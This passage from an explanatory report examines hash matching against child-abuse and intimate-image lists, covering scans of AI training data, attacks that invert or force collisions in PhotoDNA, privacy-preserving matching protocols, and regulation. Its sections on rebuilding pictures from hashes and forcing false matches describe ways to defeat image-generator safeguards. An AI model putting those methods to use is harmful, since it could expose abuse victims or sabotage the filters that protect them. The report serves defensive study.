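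4. He ran a classifier from Thorn, an American child-safety non-profit, on pictures that PhotoDNA had not matched, and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P.
5. He compared the cryptographic hashes in the dataset with a list from NCMEC, which could find only exact copies.

C3P's check in the second step also made the third step more accurate, which searched for pictures similar to the matches. A false match with a photograph of a toaster, to use Thiel's example, would have led that search to other pictures of toasters.

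The search covered more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reported that the search found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM and that outside experts validated 1,008 of them (31%). Some or all of the other 2,218 may also have been CSAM. C3P confirmed matches "where possible", according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, and about 30% of the links that Thiel checked were already dead.

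Dead links also mean that a developer who downloaded the pictures in 2022 probably received more abuse images than Thiel could find in late 2023. He told Hendrix the true number was probably at least 30% higher than what he had found, and his gut feeling was that it was two to five times as high.

Some of the pictures were on Reddit, Twitter and WordPress, even though many large platforms check uploads against hash lists. Thiel attributes this to platforms usually checking a picture only once, at upload. A picture posted before the platform began checking, or before its hash was on the list, stays up until the platform scans its old files. Similarly, a developer who scans a training collection only once will miss pictures whose hashes are added to the list later.

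### The cleaned release

LAION withdrew the dataset when Thiel published his findings and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It obtained 14 million hashes from C3P, 2.2 million from the IWF and 3,114 from Thiel (LAION, 2024). It compared them with cryptographic hashes of the dataset's pictures that it had computed in early 2023 for another purpose, so nobody had to download or view the pictures. LAION removed the 2,236 links that matched. C3P's list matched 1,129 of them, the IWF's 18 and Thiel's 1,714, with some overlap.

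LAION's comparison could find only exact copies, and websites often compress or resize the pictures they publish. LAION therefore goes too far when it calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to CSAM known to its partners and says that this refutes claims of many thousands. Its reason for calling the figure an upper bound is that many of the links are probably dead. The two charities' 16.2 million hashes matched at most 1,147 links, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236, nearly half, came only from Thiel's much shorter list, which he had compiled partly by perceptual matching. A scan that used only the charities' cryptographic hashes would have missed all of those, though some were presumably new finds and not altered copies of listed pictures.

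LAION then removed far more entries than the hash lists had matched. It dropped 65 million entries, 1.1% of the dataset, that had an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the text. It also released a stricter version without most of the pornography, which dropped 176 million entries, or 3%. LAION chose 0.95 because nearly all of the matches scored above 0.99 and, it says, none scored below 0.95. This reasoning is partly circular, since Thiel had concentrated his search on high-scoring pictures. LAION's log of the work also lists 92 of his finds with scores below 0.95.

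Thiel had worried that if LAION removed only the abusive links, anyone with an old copy of the dataset could compare the two versions and get a list of links to CSAM. The large deletion also made those links harder to pick out, because the new release omits tens of millions of harmless links along with them.

Thiel could do this only because LAION had published its list. He expects that other companies' training data has the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders cannot check. His team scanned no public datasets other than LAION's, according to Fortune (2023).

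### NudeNet

In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) found a much higher concentration of abuse images in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Researchers use it to train nudity classifiers. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that C3P's staff used image matching and manual review to find nearly 680 pictures that they knew or suspected to be CSAM or other abusive images of minors. More than 120 of these, about 18%, showed victims whom the police had identified or whom C3P otherwise knew. C3P did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so this too is probably an undercount.

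C3P's count works out to about one picture in 1,000. Thiel's 3,226 suspected instances were one in 10,000 of the entries he examined, even though he had picked the most suspicious ones. Some of the difference is probably because C3P counted a wider range of harmful pictures and its staff could look at them. But abuse images are also likely to be most common in a collection made up largely of nudes from the web, and the same goes for NCII.

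A download site had offered NudeNet since June 2019 and removed the identified images after C3P sent it a notice. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. In a sample of 50 of these works, 13 had used the pictures and 29 had used such a classifier. So some of the nudity filters that researchers use, which are the main alternative to hash matching for new pictures, were trained partly on pictures of abused children. This would have been easy to avoid, because PhotoDNA could have checked all of NudeNet in under two days at five pictures a second.

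### Amazon's million reports

Amazon's scan was far larger, and nearly all of its matches were wrong. In 2025 the company compared billions of pictures and videos from the public web with hashes of known CSAM before training its models on them. It found 1,098,047 possible matches, deleted them and reported them to NCMEC. After people reviewed the matches, Amazon concluded that 4,376 were CSAM and the other 99.6% were false positives, and it retracted those 1,093,671 reports.

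In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and presented them as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. It took most of a year to become clear that this was misleading. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn partly blames NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" box that companies ticked both for pictures a model had made and for old photographs in training data.

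Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) revealed in January where the reports came from. An Amazon spokesperson said that none of them involved AI-generated material. According to the full article, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the spokesperson also said that the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned about the false positives only the week before. Amazon (2026) gave the exact numbers in an April letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, where it also said that it had added filters to reduce the errors.

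Even the correct reports were of little use at first. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, and the 1.1 million from Amazon contained nothing that could help find an offender or a victim. According to Pfefferkorn's contact at NCMEC, Amazon's reports did not include the file or even its hash. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024 and had set up a separate channel so that these reports would not dilute its other reports.

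Other companies sent NCMEC more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data that year, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). An NCMEC official had described these reports to Bloomberg as "a handful", but 12,000 is a small number only in comparison with a million.

The table compares the four scans.

| Data | Size | Suspected abuse images | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B, Thiel's search | 5.85 billion links, 32 million examined | 3,226 | 1,008 (31%) |
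| LAION-5B, LAION's cleaning | 5.85 billion links | 2,236 | not checked |
| NudeNet | more than 700,000 pictures | nearly 680 | more than 120 show known victims (18%) |
| Amazon's web data | billions of pictures and videos | 1,098,047 | 4,376 (0.4%) |

Only Amazon's percentage measures precision, because Amazon had all of its matches reviewed and found that the unconfirmed ones were wrong. Most of Thiel's unconfirmed matches may well have been right.

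A rough calculation suggests that Amazon could have got 1.09 million false matches without a very loose threshold. Amazon's statements do not name the hash function, the threshold or the list. Suppose it scanned 5 billion pictures against a list as long as NCMEC's, with 12.1 million hashes. That makes about 60 million billion pairs, of which one in 55 billion would be a false match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured a higher rate for PhotoDNA on celebrity portraits, about one in 20 billion, at the stricter of their two thresholds. Amazon's threshold could still have been looser than theirs, because ordinary web pictures are less alike than portraits. Copies of the same harmless picture may also have inflated Amazon's total.

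Amazon's precision was so low mainly because known CSAM is rare on the public web. If the company scanned 5 billion images, the 4,376 confirmed ones were fewer than one in a million. When matches are that rare, even an accurate hash function will produce mostly false ones. The same would happen when checking a generator's outputs.

### Why a loose threshold suits training data

Amazon used the same threshold to decide whether to delete a matched picture and whether to report it. That threshold was sensible for deletion but bad for reporting.

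Amazon deleted 250 harmless pictures for every picture of a child's abuse it removed. That trade is easy to justify, because a developer loses almost nothing by deleting a harmless picture. If Amazon scanned 5 billion pictures, its false positives were about 0.02% of them. LAION lost about 1% of its dataset and still said that this did not significantly affect the dataset's scale. A looser threshold also finds more altered copies, which matters here because pictures on the web have often been cropped. At the looser of Steinebach's two thresholds, PhotoDNA missed less than half as many slightly cropped everyday scenes as at the stricter one.

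Reports are different because someone has to deal with them. At a minute each, checking 1.1 million matches takes about 18,000 hours, or roughly ten years of work for one person. If the company does not do this work, it falls to NCMEC and the police, who also have to read reports about children in immediate danger. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* quotes NCMEC's complaint to Grassley that millions of reports from several companies lack basic information and waste "valuable and limited law enforcement resources".

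A developer can avoid the conflict by deleting every match and reporting only those that a person has confirmed. Amazon now has people review matches from the public web before it reports them, and it includes the address where each picture was found, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. It is unclear whether the new filters have also made Amazon delete fewer pictures. If they have, it may be needlessly leaving in some altered copies.

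Deleting too much training data can harm a model. Creţu and colleagues found that models trained without pictures of children also had trouble generating related subjects, such as playgrounds, or young women when prompted with "woman" or "mother". But the researchers had tried to remove an entire category of people. False matches with a hash list would have to be hundreds of times more common than Amazon's to have a comparable effect, unless they were concentrated in one narrow kind of picture.

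Amazon has not published how many of the 4,376 confirmed images a stricter threshold would also have caught, so the benefit of the loose threshold is unknown. If a stricter one would have caught 4,300, the extra million deletions removed only 76 more confirmed images, though they still did little harm.

### Intimate images of adults

Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg that they also scan training data for CSAM. Google and OpenAI had found and reported some, Anthropic had reported none, and Meta did not comment on whether it had found any. In these statements, none of the companies mentioned StopNCII's list of adults' intimate images, and there seems to be no public record of any developer scanning training data against it.

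Training data probably does contain non-consensual intimate images. Thiel wrote in a post, quoted by the blogger Muffett, that LAION-5B contained "a much larger number" of them than of CSAM. He gave Hendrix the example of somebody's nude mirror selfie, which the person most likely never wanted to be public. But he did not publish a count, and it is hard to see how he could have made one, since an adult's nude selfie looks the same whether someone stole it from her phone or she posted it publicly herself.

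A hash list partly solves this problem, because an entry in StopNCII records that somebody objected. Matching against the list would still find only a small part of the NCII in a web collection. Many people whose pictures are on the web do not know it, or have never heard of StopNCII. Many of the pictures on the list were also never public, because the service encourages people to submit a picture when they fear somebody will post it. A scan that found few matches could therefore mean that the collection contained little NCII, that the victims pictured in it had not used StopNCII, or that the service had worked and the pictures had stayed private.

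Nobody could check the matches as Amazon did, because only the victims have the listed pictures. This hardly matters for deletion, though. If a developer compared 5 billion pictures with a list of 2 million hashes, it would delete about 180,000 harmless pictures at the false-match rate estimated for Amazon. At the much higher rate that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured for portraits at the looser threshold, it would delete about 16 million, or 0.3%, which is less than a third of what LAION dropped as a precaution. The American duty to report CSAM would not apply to adults' pictures, so the developer could delete the matches without reporting them.

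The obstacles are more likely to be about permission. Victims gave StopNCII their hashes to stop people sharing the pictures, and SWGfL would have to decide whether that purpose covers scanning training data. Meta would be an obvious company to try it first, since it helped develop StopNCII, already uses the list on its platforms and says it scans its training data for CSAM.

A developer can remove adults' NCII from training data more thoroughly by deleting all the pornography a classifier can find. This removes leaked pictures whether or not anyone has listed them, and nobody has to judge consent. LAION's stricter release does roughly this. However, it also removes lawful nudes. According to The Register, Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained popular for making explicit pictures because many users were dissatisfied with version 2.0, whose developers had filtered such pictures out of the training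 data. The filtering was also incomplete, since Creţu and colleagues cite work showing that the 2.x models could still produce sexually explicit pictures. A scan against StopNCII's list would be most useful to developers who choose to keep pornography in their training data.

### What removal achieves

Deleting a listed picture from the training data stops the model from memorising that copy. This helps most with pictures that occur many times. Thiel found repeated copies of the same abuse images in LAION-5B and thought they could reinforce the likeness of particular victims. An exact-hash scan may miss some of these copies because each website may have saved the picture differently.

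Removing pictures from training data also matters to victims, even if the model would never have reproduced them. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, told 404 Media that for a child whose abuse images have circulated, getting them excluded from anywhere on the internet, including datasets, "is massive". A developer who deletes the pictures also stops using them to build a product. This is a good reason to scan for adults' images as well.

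Removing these matches from training data probably has little effect on whether models can produce new abuse images. According to Thiel's report, the CSAM in LAION-5B likely had some influence on what models could produce, but did not necessarily add drastically to what they could already do by combining sexual content with pictures of children. The few thousand pictures that these scans found are a tiny part of what a model learns from, and a model can make new fakes of adults without having trained on any picture in a hash list.

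Cleaning a dataset also doesn't change the models already trained on it. Thiel estimated in 2023 that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. When LAION released its cleaned dataset, he praised the work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway ML, which had released version 1.5 nearly two years earlier, took it down that same week, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

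## What a hash list can leak or be made to block

A developer needs access to a hash list to check images against it. NCMEC already shares its CSAM hashes with 78 companies, and each developer that joined would add another place where a list could leak. NCMEC has told users of Take It Down that nobody can recreate a picture from its hash, but if that is wrong, a leaked list could expose the people it is meant to protect.

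### Rebuilding a picture from its hash

*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim with celebrity portraits. The researchers trained a generative model on an old graphics card to turn hashes back into pictures. This partly worked for PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and aHash, a simple function similar to Ofcom's toy example. The reconstructions often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and some of the background. The researchers judged by eye that the reconstructions from PhotoDNA hashes were the best.

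They also hashed each reconstruction and its original and counted the bits that agreed. Two unrelated pictures already agree on about half of their PDQ bits, so the researchers are too generous when they argue that even a score of 50% means they recovered half of the picture's features. Reconstructions from PDQ hashes agreed with their originals on 54.8% of bits, only about 12 bits better than chance. Some of those 12 may reflect only the layout that all portraits share, and the researchers give no score for pairs of unrelated portraits. Even the best reconstruction from a PDQ hash was 78 bits away from its original, so a filter with the usual threshold of 31 would not have matched the two.

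Madden and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same year, that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash hashes protect privacy well enough. They tried to reconstruct handwritten digits, celebrity portraits and varied photographs from their hashes. They had some success with PhotoDNA hashes of digits and portraits, but could not match the reconstructed faces to the right people. They recovered nothing meaningful from any of the three functions' hashes of the varied photographs.

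The two tests' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both used portraits from the same collection, and in both, PhotoDNA hashes revealed the most about the original image. Hawkes and colleagues counted a reconstruction as a success if it recovered hair and face shape, while Madden and colleagues required a recognisable person. A model trained only on portraits will turn almost any hash into a portrait, so much of the convincing detail may come from the training data rather than the hash. A better test would show people a reconstruction beside ten similar portraits, one of them the original, and count how often they picked the original.

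Neither team tested nudes. Madden and colleagues attribute their failures to the difficulty of reconstructing varied pictures. Intimate pictures have many poses and framings in common, so they may be easier to reconstruct. A model trained on lawful nudes might well recover the pose and rough body shape from a hash. The resulting nude would probably not show an identifiable person, so it would be much less harmful than the original picture, but it would still reveal more than victims have been told to expect.

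A newer paper, *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026), also contradicts the promise. It gives a mathematical description of PhotoDNA and uses it to recover the rough shapes in a picture from its hash. Hawkes and colleagues had written to NCMEC twice in late 2023 about their own results, but had received no reply when they published. Hawkes and colleagues advise people to submit only pictures that are already online or likely to appear there soon. Most people who turn to these services because of a threat could still submit their pictures under this advice.

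### Recognising a picture from its hash

Recognising a picture from its hash is much easier than rebuilding it. Hua, Namavari and colleagues (2021) point out in *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing* that anyone who holds a hash can search a collection of pictures for one that matches. An employee with a copy of StopNCII's list and a folder of leaked nudes could find out which of the pictures somebody had reported. The list contains no names, but leaked pictures often circulate with the name of the person shown.

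A check inside a generator can reveal to any user whether a picture is on the list. A man who uploads his former partner's picture and gets a refusal may conclude that she has reported it. Keeping the list secret does not prevent this, but the operator can make the reason less obvious by giving the same message for every kind of refusal.

### Longer hashes collide less but reveal more

A short hash has few possible values, so more pictures share each one, which causes false matches. Lengthening the hash can reduce these, but only by recording more about each picture. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel therefore warn that a longer hash would also increase the risk of leaks.

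The table compares the functions on portraits. The last column uses structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical pictures.

| Function | Bits | Effective length | PDQ bits shared by reconstruction and original (Hawkes and colleagues) | Structural similarity (Madden and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 | 29.2 to 34.2 | 61.3% | 0.57 |
| PDQ | 256 | not measured | 54.8% | 0.44 |
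| NeuralHash | 96 | 30.7 | 53.2% | 0.29 |

In both tests, longer hashes gave closer reconstructions but did not reliably reduce false matches. PhotoDNA's hash is 12 times as long as NeuralHash's, yet at the looser threshold it separates portraits slightly worse. Someone trying to rebuild the picture can use every bit of the hash, including differences that a filter has to ignore because they are smaller than its threshold.

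How much a hash leaks depends on more than its length. aHash is shorter than NeuralHash, yet reconstructions from it scored 57.7% on the PDQ measure, better than reconstructions from PDQ itself. Its bits are easy to interpret because each one records whether a known part of the picture is light or dark. A function whose bits were harder to interpret could therefore leak less without being shorter.

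Madden and colleagues' defence of flipping bits at random also partly hides the picture. Their sample portraits changed visibly after they flipped a tenth of the bits, but the average structural similarity for PhotoDNA hashes of varied photographs stayed at 0.41. Flipping three tenths of the bits lowered it to 0.21, but a list altered that much would be nearly useless for matching.

### Wrong entries

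StopNCII never sees the pictures, so somebody could submit hashes of a rival's advertisement or a performer's paid work, or choose the wrong file. There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens.

Suppose a man submits the hash of a photograph from a lingerie shop's catalogue to the list. When the shop posts the photograph on a social network, the network removes it, the shop complains, and a moderator finds an ordinary advertisement. But if the shop's designer uploads the same photograph to an image editor to change the background, and the editor refuses without saying why, she will probably use another program. The editor's operator never hears about the mistake, and the entry could stay on the list for years.

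Checking the source pictures, as NCMEC and the IWF do, prevents this kind of mistake but not every wrongful match. Deryck and colleagues made harmless pictures match listed ones in PhotoDNA close to 100% of the time. Madden and colleagues failed every time they tried to make a picture match a chosen hash, with all three functions. But their attacker could not study the functions' code, and PhotoDNA's code has leaked, so an operator should plan for attackers who can force matches.

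Somebody could send such a picture to a person who then innocently uploads it to a generator. If the operator automatically reports matches to the police, that person could come under suspicion unless a reviewer opens the picture first. If nobody verifies submissions to the list, a troublemaker can skip this trick and submit the harmless picture itself.

The organisation that keeps the list could also misuse it. Hawkes and colleagues recount that when Apple planned to scan photos, critics worried that a government might press Apple or NCMEC to add hashes of other material. The hash of a protest photograph looks like any other hash, so a developer would not notice it on the list. Hua and colleagues leave open how to hold a list's keeper accountable for flagging harmless pictures. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) have since worked on public verification of systems that match hashes privately.

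The most useful safeguard is for a person to review the first match with each unverified entry, as Ofcom expects of platforms. The generator can refuse the picture in the meantime. If the picture shows a nude adult and the reviewer cannot tell whether the entry belongs on the list, it should probably stay. Review requires the operator to store the user's picture for a while, which reduces the user's privacy.

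Some mistakes will be found only if users can complain. The operator could offer a review with every refusal, whatever the reason, so that the offer does not reveal whether the picture is on a list. The operator also needs a way to report wrong entries to the list's keeper. Submitters can withdraw their own StopNCII cases, but someone who listed a rival's advertisement on purpose is unlikely to do so. Until the keeper removes a wrong entry, the operator can ignore it on its own service.

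*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) calls it an open research problem to build a perceptual hash system that avoids such vulnerabilities without relying on people to check the matches or on the server to keep something secret. For now, a generator that uses these lists needs at least one of those protections.

### Who runs the check

**The developer holds the list.** This is the simplest arrangement and by far the fastest, and users' pictures stay with the developer. It is probably the only practical way to scan billions of training pictures. But every copy of the list can leak, and each must be updated when the keeper removes a wrong entry. Giving copies to a few more large companies would add little to the existing risk of a leak, but giving them to hundreds of small developers could add a lot.

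**A trusted body runs the check.** The developer sends each picture to the body, which compares it with the list and returns the result. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service already works like this, and according to Hua and colleagues, it hashes each picture on arrival and then deletes the picture. The list stays in one place, so a single correction applies to every developer. The body could also notice when an entry matches uploads from many unrelated people, which might mean somebody had listed a popular, harmless picture.

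However, the body would receive everything that users upload or make. Sending only hashes is better, but the body could still recognise any picture it already knew. A service that makes 10 million pictures a day would also need about 116 checks a second, while the default limit Thiel encountered at Microsoft was five.

**A cryptographic protocol compares the hashes.** The developer and the list's keeper exchange scrambled data and learn whether there is a match, ideally without learning anything else. Hawkes and colleagues recommend a similar protocol for Take It Down that would show a platform only the reported hashes that match pictures it stores. They know of no suitable existing protocol and give no cost estimate.

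Researchers have measured related designs on different machines, so the times below are only roughly comparable.

| Design | Hashes on the list | Time per picture | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, sending part of the list | 8.4 million | 0.4 seconds | 7 MB |
| Hua and colleagues, with the list kept secret | 1 million | 20 seconds | 2,400 MB |
| Kulshrestha and Mayer | 1 million | 27.5 seconds, plus 37 for set-up | not given |
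| *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* | 1,000 | over 100 seconds | not given |

The fastest design protects the user's picture rather than the hash list, which is the wrong priority for a generator. Hua and colleagues made it for people who want to check pictures they receive in encrypted messages. The user's device sends a deliberately vague version of the hash, and the server returns every entry that might fit, on average about 9% of the list in one of their tests. A developer making millions of queries could soon collect the whole list. The vague hash also protects users less when they check the same picture repeatedly, because the server can combine the queries, and people who use generators often retry with nearly the same picture.

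The version that keeps the list secret needs too much computing and bandwidth. Each picture takes 20 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of traffic, so checking 10 million pictures a day would need about 2,300 servers and produce 24 petabytes of traffic daily. A list of 2 million hashes would roughly double both figures.

Kulshrestha and Mayer's protocol for encrypted messaging, described in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, is no faster. Hua and colleagues report that it also missed almost 17% of slightly altered pictures. The 27.5-second time excludes network delays because both sides of the test ran on one computer.

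*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* proposes the strictest protection, for a registry of generated pictures. The hashes stay encrypted throughout, and no single organisation can decrypt them. Each comparison took 0.137 seconds on a server with 56 processor cores, so checking one picture against 2 million hashes would take that server about three days. The work can be spread over many machines, even untrusted ones, but the paper acknowledges that the design may be impractical at large scale. It also sketches an alternative that splits each hash among several organisations. Such systems are generally faster, but the paper gives no timings.

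Apple's abandoned system used cryptography to enforce a minimum number of matches. According to IETF's *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications*, the server could access the details of matches only once their number passed that minimum. Such a minimum would not suit a generator, which has to decide about each picture separately.

A newer design reduces the delay by doing the slow part in advance. In *Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026), the sender of a file runs one full private check. The recipient can then quickly confirm that the file passed and that nobody has revoked the result since. The protocol computes the hash itself, so a dishonest sender cannot substitute the hash of a different file. The protocol is designed to detect malicious software, but if somebody adapted it to pictures, a generator could check each output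 once and a social network could confirm the result when the user posted it. The generator would still have to run the slow check on every picture.

For now, sending hashes to a trusted body seems the best way to check uploads, especially for smaller developers. It means far fewer parties hold the list and makes wrong entries easier to correct, though it does not hide users' pictures completely. Large developers that scan training data will probably still need their own copies of the list.

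## Hash matching in service: platforms, AI companies and regulators

Social networks and search engines have compared pictures with hash lists for years, and some publish counts. Image generators have a much shorter record, and most of the evidence about them is the companies' own promises and summaries. Nearly all of that evidence concerns CSAM. No company seems to have said publicly that its image generator checks StopNCII's list of adults' intimate images.

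### What platforms and search engines report

Microsoft has published the clearest count of images acted on using StopNCII's list of hashes. It reported in September 2024 that Bing had acted on 268,899 images by the end of August, during a trial that compared image search results with the list. Google announced a year later that its search engine would begin using the hashes. Counts from Google, or from the social networks that use the list, are hard to find.

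Bing's count shows that the list matches many pictures on the open web, but not how many people this helped. If forty websites host copies of one woman's picture, Bing may count forty images. Hiding them from search results makes them much harder to find, but the websites still host them. The count may also include wrong matches that nobody noticed, and it leaves out every altered copy that failed to match.

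A low count would be just as hard to interpret because, as with a scan of training data, it could mean either that the listed pictures had stayed private or that the list misses most of the abuse.

StopNCII's hash list probably misses most intimate image abuse. In a September announcement, Ofcom (2026) cited SWGfL research suggesting that over 369,000 women in Britain experience such abuse every year. StopNCII is open to adults in many countries and took about four years to reach 785,000 cases. Unless Britain is very unusual, only a small minority of victims can have used it.

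The data on CSAM is better. Thorn, an American non-profit, sells a detection tool called Safer, which 86 companies used in 2025 to check 415 billion files. According to Thorn's *2025 Impact*, 1,458,545 of these files matched a hash of known CSAM, or about one in 285,000. Microsoft's figures for 2024 work out at about one in 370,000. In Thorn's data, a classifier flagged another 3,844,868 files as suspected CSAM.

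The classifier therefore flagged 72% of the suspected files. Thorn does not report how many of them a person later confirmed, and classifiers make many mistakes. But even if half of the classifier's files were harmless, it would still have found more CSAM than hash matching did. The files came from ordinary platforms, where hash matching should work best because people mostly share existing files.

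Thorn's figures also give a rough upper limit on the rate of false matches. If Safer compared every file with a list as long as NCMEC's, it made about 5 billion billion comparisons. Even if all 1.46 million matches were wrong, the rate would be one false match in 3.4 trillion comparisons. Amazon's scan of its training data implied a rate about 60 times as high, presumably because Amazon chose a loose threshold.

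At a false-match rate of one in 3.4 trillion comparisons, the hypothetical service that makes 10 million pictures a day and checks them against 2 million hashes would get about six false matches a day. PhotoDNA's results on celebrity portraits implied 1,000 a day. If ten outputs a day really did copy a listed picture, most of the service's blocks would be correct at the lower rate, compared with about 1% at PhotoDNA's.

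That is probably too optimistic for a generator. Thorn does not say how many of the 415 billion files Safer compared by perceptual hash and how many it checked only for exact copies. Ordinary files also vary much more than nudes do. But the ceiling shows that the celebrity portraits were a hard test, and that operators can choose thresholds that produce few false matches if they accept missing more altered copies.

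### Which checks AI companies run for CSAM

The IWF offers its hash list to AI companies that become members. Its *Generative AI Model Providers* recommends using the list to stop known abuse images from being uploaded to a generator or used to train one, but does not mention comparing outputs with the list. Membership fees depend on a company's size and sector.

The IWF is particularly concerned about LoRAs, small add-ons that adjust an existing model. Offenders train them on real pictures of a child and then use them to make realistic new abuse images of that child. A company that lets customers train add-ons on its servers could check the training pictures they upload. This would work like an ordinary input check, but blocking these pictures could prevent thousands of new images instead of one.

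In 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, another American non-profit, persuaded AI companies to adopt a set of child-safety principles. Amazon's AI business, Stability AI, and the model-hosting websites Civitai and Hugging Face were among those that worked on Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). *Safety by Design* recommends that developers avoid training data from sources known to be risky, remove any CSAM they detect and report any they confirm. It also recommends that they address the risk that a model trained on both pictures of children and adult pornography could learn to combine them.

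Stability AI, which developed much of Stable Diffusion, has turned these principles into specific promises. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, the company promises to detect CSAM in training data, inputs and outputs. It does not specify whether it will use hashes or classifiers, but the promise covers AI-generated CSAM, most of which is new, so a hash list alone would not be enough.

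OpenAI has been more specific about its methods. In its December 2024 safety documentation for Sora, its video generator, it described using Safer to compare uploads with known CSAM, and Thorn's classifier to look for abuse images that nobody had hashed yet. This combination is sensible for an input check because hashes identify known images with little doubt, and the classifier can detect others, though less reliably.

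Several large developers scan their training data for CSAM, and Amazon is known to use hashes for this. Checking training data and inputs against CSAM hash lists is therefore fairly well established. It is much less clear whether anyone checks finished outputs against them.

The progress reports do not settle this. Eleven companies had signed up to the principles by the end of the first year, according to Thorn's summary of what they reported about themselves:

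- They had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content.
- They had removed hundreds of models that people had built to make child abuse images.
- They had filtered several training datasets for CSAM and other abusive material.
- They had shown users millions of warning messages.

These are real achievements if the numbers are right, but we can learn almost nothing about hash matching from them. A blocked attempt could be an uploaded picture that matched a hash, a written request containing a forbidden word, or an output rejected by a classifier. The figures also don't include the total number of requests or an estimate of how many attempts succeeded. Reports would be far more useful if they gave separate counts for each kind of check and the number of errors reviewers found, and these details should not help offenders much.

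Some of these commitments may become harder to avoid. Thorn led a working group that drafted an international standard on child protection in AI development, and the draft advanced to a vote in September 2025. Thorn also says it helped secure a requirement in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act that companies document how they remove CSAM from training data. This documentation could at least show which hash lists a developer used and when it last scanned its data.

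### Adults' pictures

The principles apply only to the abuse of children. Thorn mentions adult NCII as another problem readers might adapt them to, but Stability AI's commitments do not include it. An AI company can therefore keep all of these commitments without using StopNCII's list.

The technical obstacles to an input check are small, at least for the largest companies. Meta and Microsoft already use StopNCII's hashes on other services, Google has said it will, and all three run image generators. Any of them could check images uploaded to its generator against these hashes, if SWGfL agreed to the new use.

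The check would probably help most where customers train their own models. Suppose a man uploads twenty intimate photographs of his former partner to a service that makes custom add-ons. If she has listed even a few of them, the service could refuse the whole set, so a hash function that misses some altered copies would still work reasonably well. The check would not help if he used ordinary holiday photographs or trained the add-on on his own computer.

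### Why NIST gives outputs to classifiers

Official advice in the United States does not propose checking a generator's outputs against a hash list. NIST's report on synthetic content discusses only classifiers for output filtering. It covers hashes separately, as a way to recognise AI-generated images that someone has already confirmed as abusive.

NIST does not argue against hashing outputs. The division follows from the fact that only a classifier can judge a new picture. NIST expects shared hash databases to slow the spread of abusive fakes and spare victims further exposure, after somebody has made them. (One sentence of the published report claims that hashing "will prevent all harms", but the word "not" is evidently missing, because the rest of the sentence describes only a reduction.)

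Developers publish little about how they train the classifiers that filter outputs or what those classifiers block. A classifier's accuracy depends on the examples that people have labelled and on how well the developer keeps up with new kinds of abuse. Classifiers are best at recognising obvious nudity, so they may overlook a picture that is degrading without being explicit.

Classifiers are also no better than people at determining consent. A service that bans all nudity doesn't need to determine it, and its classifier will block nude pictures whether or not they are on a hash list. Adding the list would block only the few listed pictures that the classifier missed. A service that allows nudity has much more use for the list, because an entry is one of the few signs that somebody objects to a particular picture.

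NIST points out that a hash database returns only a yes or no, without context. A person may have agreed to let her photograph be used to make a new picture but not to its distribution, and a database entry can't record that difference. Synthetic pictures of people whose age is unclear are also hard to classify. NIST considers human vetting necessary for accurate labels but notes that it harms reviewers' mental health.

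NIST also mentions that a service could keep a record of every image its generator makes, and later check whether a suspicious picture is close to one of them. This would not block anything, but it could help a victim or the police find out which service produced a fake. Nobody has studied the idea much. Storing the images would create a privacy problem, which storing only hashes would reduce but not remove.

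### Ofcom's measure on intimate images

Britain has gone further than voluntary promises. In its *Statement* (2026) of 18 May, Ofcom decided to recommend hash matching for adults' intimate images ahead of the other safety measures it had proposed in 2025. The measure has been in force since 30 September 2026.

Ofcom recommends StopNCII by name and wants companies to use a database at least as good. It puts its recommendations in codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. A company can choose another method but must prove that it is equally effective. Companies that break their duties under the Act face fines of up to 10% of global annual revenue.

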